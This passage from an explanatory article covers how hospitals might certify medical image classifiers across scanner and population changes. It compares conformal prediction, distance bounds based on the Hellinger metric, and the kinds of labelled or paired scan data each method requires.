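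For other kinds of change, the verifier must consider every original that could have produced the received scan. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) points out that these originals may differ from the images produced by applying the change to the received scan. Suppose a hospital calibrates its sets of categories to include the correct one for at least 90% of patients on its old scanner, and paired scans show that the set of possible originals includes the true one for 95% of patients. The enlarged set of categories then includes the correct one for at least 85% of patients. This guarantee requires no diagnoses from the new scanner, but it assumes that the patient population stays the same. The enlarged set may also contain too many categories to help a doctor.

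### Bounds for every population within a set distance

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, bound the average error on any population within a set distance of the original one. They use the Hellinger distance H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. For a list of possible outcomes with probabilities pᵢ at one hospital and qᵢ at the other,

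H² = 1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ).

If the original error rate is e, the new error rate is at most

e + 2H(1 − H²)√(2 − H²)·√(e(1 − e)) + H²(2 − H²)(1 − 2e),

as long as H² is no more than 1 − √e. The formula treats the network as a black box, so it applies to networks of any size. Weber and colleagues used it on a large classifier of everyday photographs, with 99% confidence to allow for the finite sample.

The bound can be very loose. If Mount Sinai's and NIH's X-rays differed only in their pneumonia rates (34.2% and 1.2%), H would be 0.36. For a classifier with a 5% error rate at Mount Sinai, the bound on the error rate at NIH would be 45.5%. Under this change, however, the error rate could not exceed 7.5%, even if all the classifier's mistakes were on healthy people. The bound is much higher because it also covers every other kind of change at the same distance.

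Differences between images make the problem worse. If the network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital misclassified at most 0.1% of the images from each hospital, H² is at least 0.937. The formula then gives no useful limit for any classifier with an original error rate above about 0.4%. The distance may be large because of a metal marker that has no effect on the diagnosis, but the formula gives the same limit for a harmless difference as for a dangerous one of the same size.

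Even when the distance is small, its size must be known, and Weber and colleagues describe estimating it from real data as largely an open problem. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) surveys conformal methods that remain valid within a set distance of the calibration distribution. These methods depend on the same unknown distance.

### What a hospital would have to collect

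| Method | What the guarantee covers | Main assumption | Networks reached | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic proof | every image in one patient's set | the set includes the real scan | 17 million parameters for bias fields; 192 ReLUs for digits with a generator | paired scans to check the set |
| Randomized smoothing | every image in the set, with high confidence | the same, and the hospital deploys the smoothed classifier | any that can run thousands of times per image | paired scans to check the set |
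| NNV3's probabilistic mode | nearly all sampled images | real changes follow the sampling distribution | 14.8 million parameters on lung X-rays | paired scans to choose the distribution |
| Conformal risk control | the average loss on future patients | future patients are exchangeable with the calibration cases | any | labelled local cases |
| Distance bound | the average error on any nearby population | a known limit on the distance | any | labelled original cases and a reliable distance estimate |

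Labelled local cases are the most direct evidence for a hospital that wants to use a classifier now. They reflect its scanner, patients, disease frequency and labelling practice together, and they can be used to test a network of any size. But a statistical certificate based on these cases does not show the cause of a failure, and the hospital needs new labelled cases whenever the scanner or the mix of patients changes.

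Paired scans can be used to answer a narrower question and are harder to collect, especially for CT. But one collection can serve many hospitals that use the same devices. If a hospital's patients change, a proof based on paired scans also stays valid for the checked images, although the chance that the set covers a new patient's scan may change.
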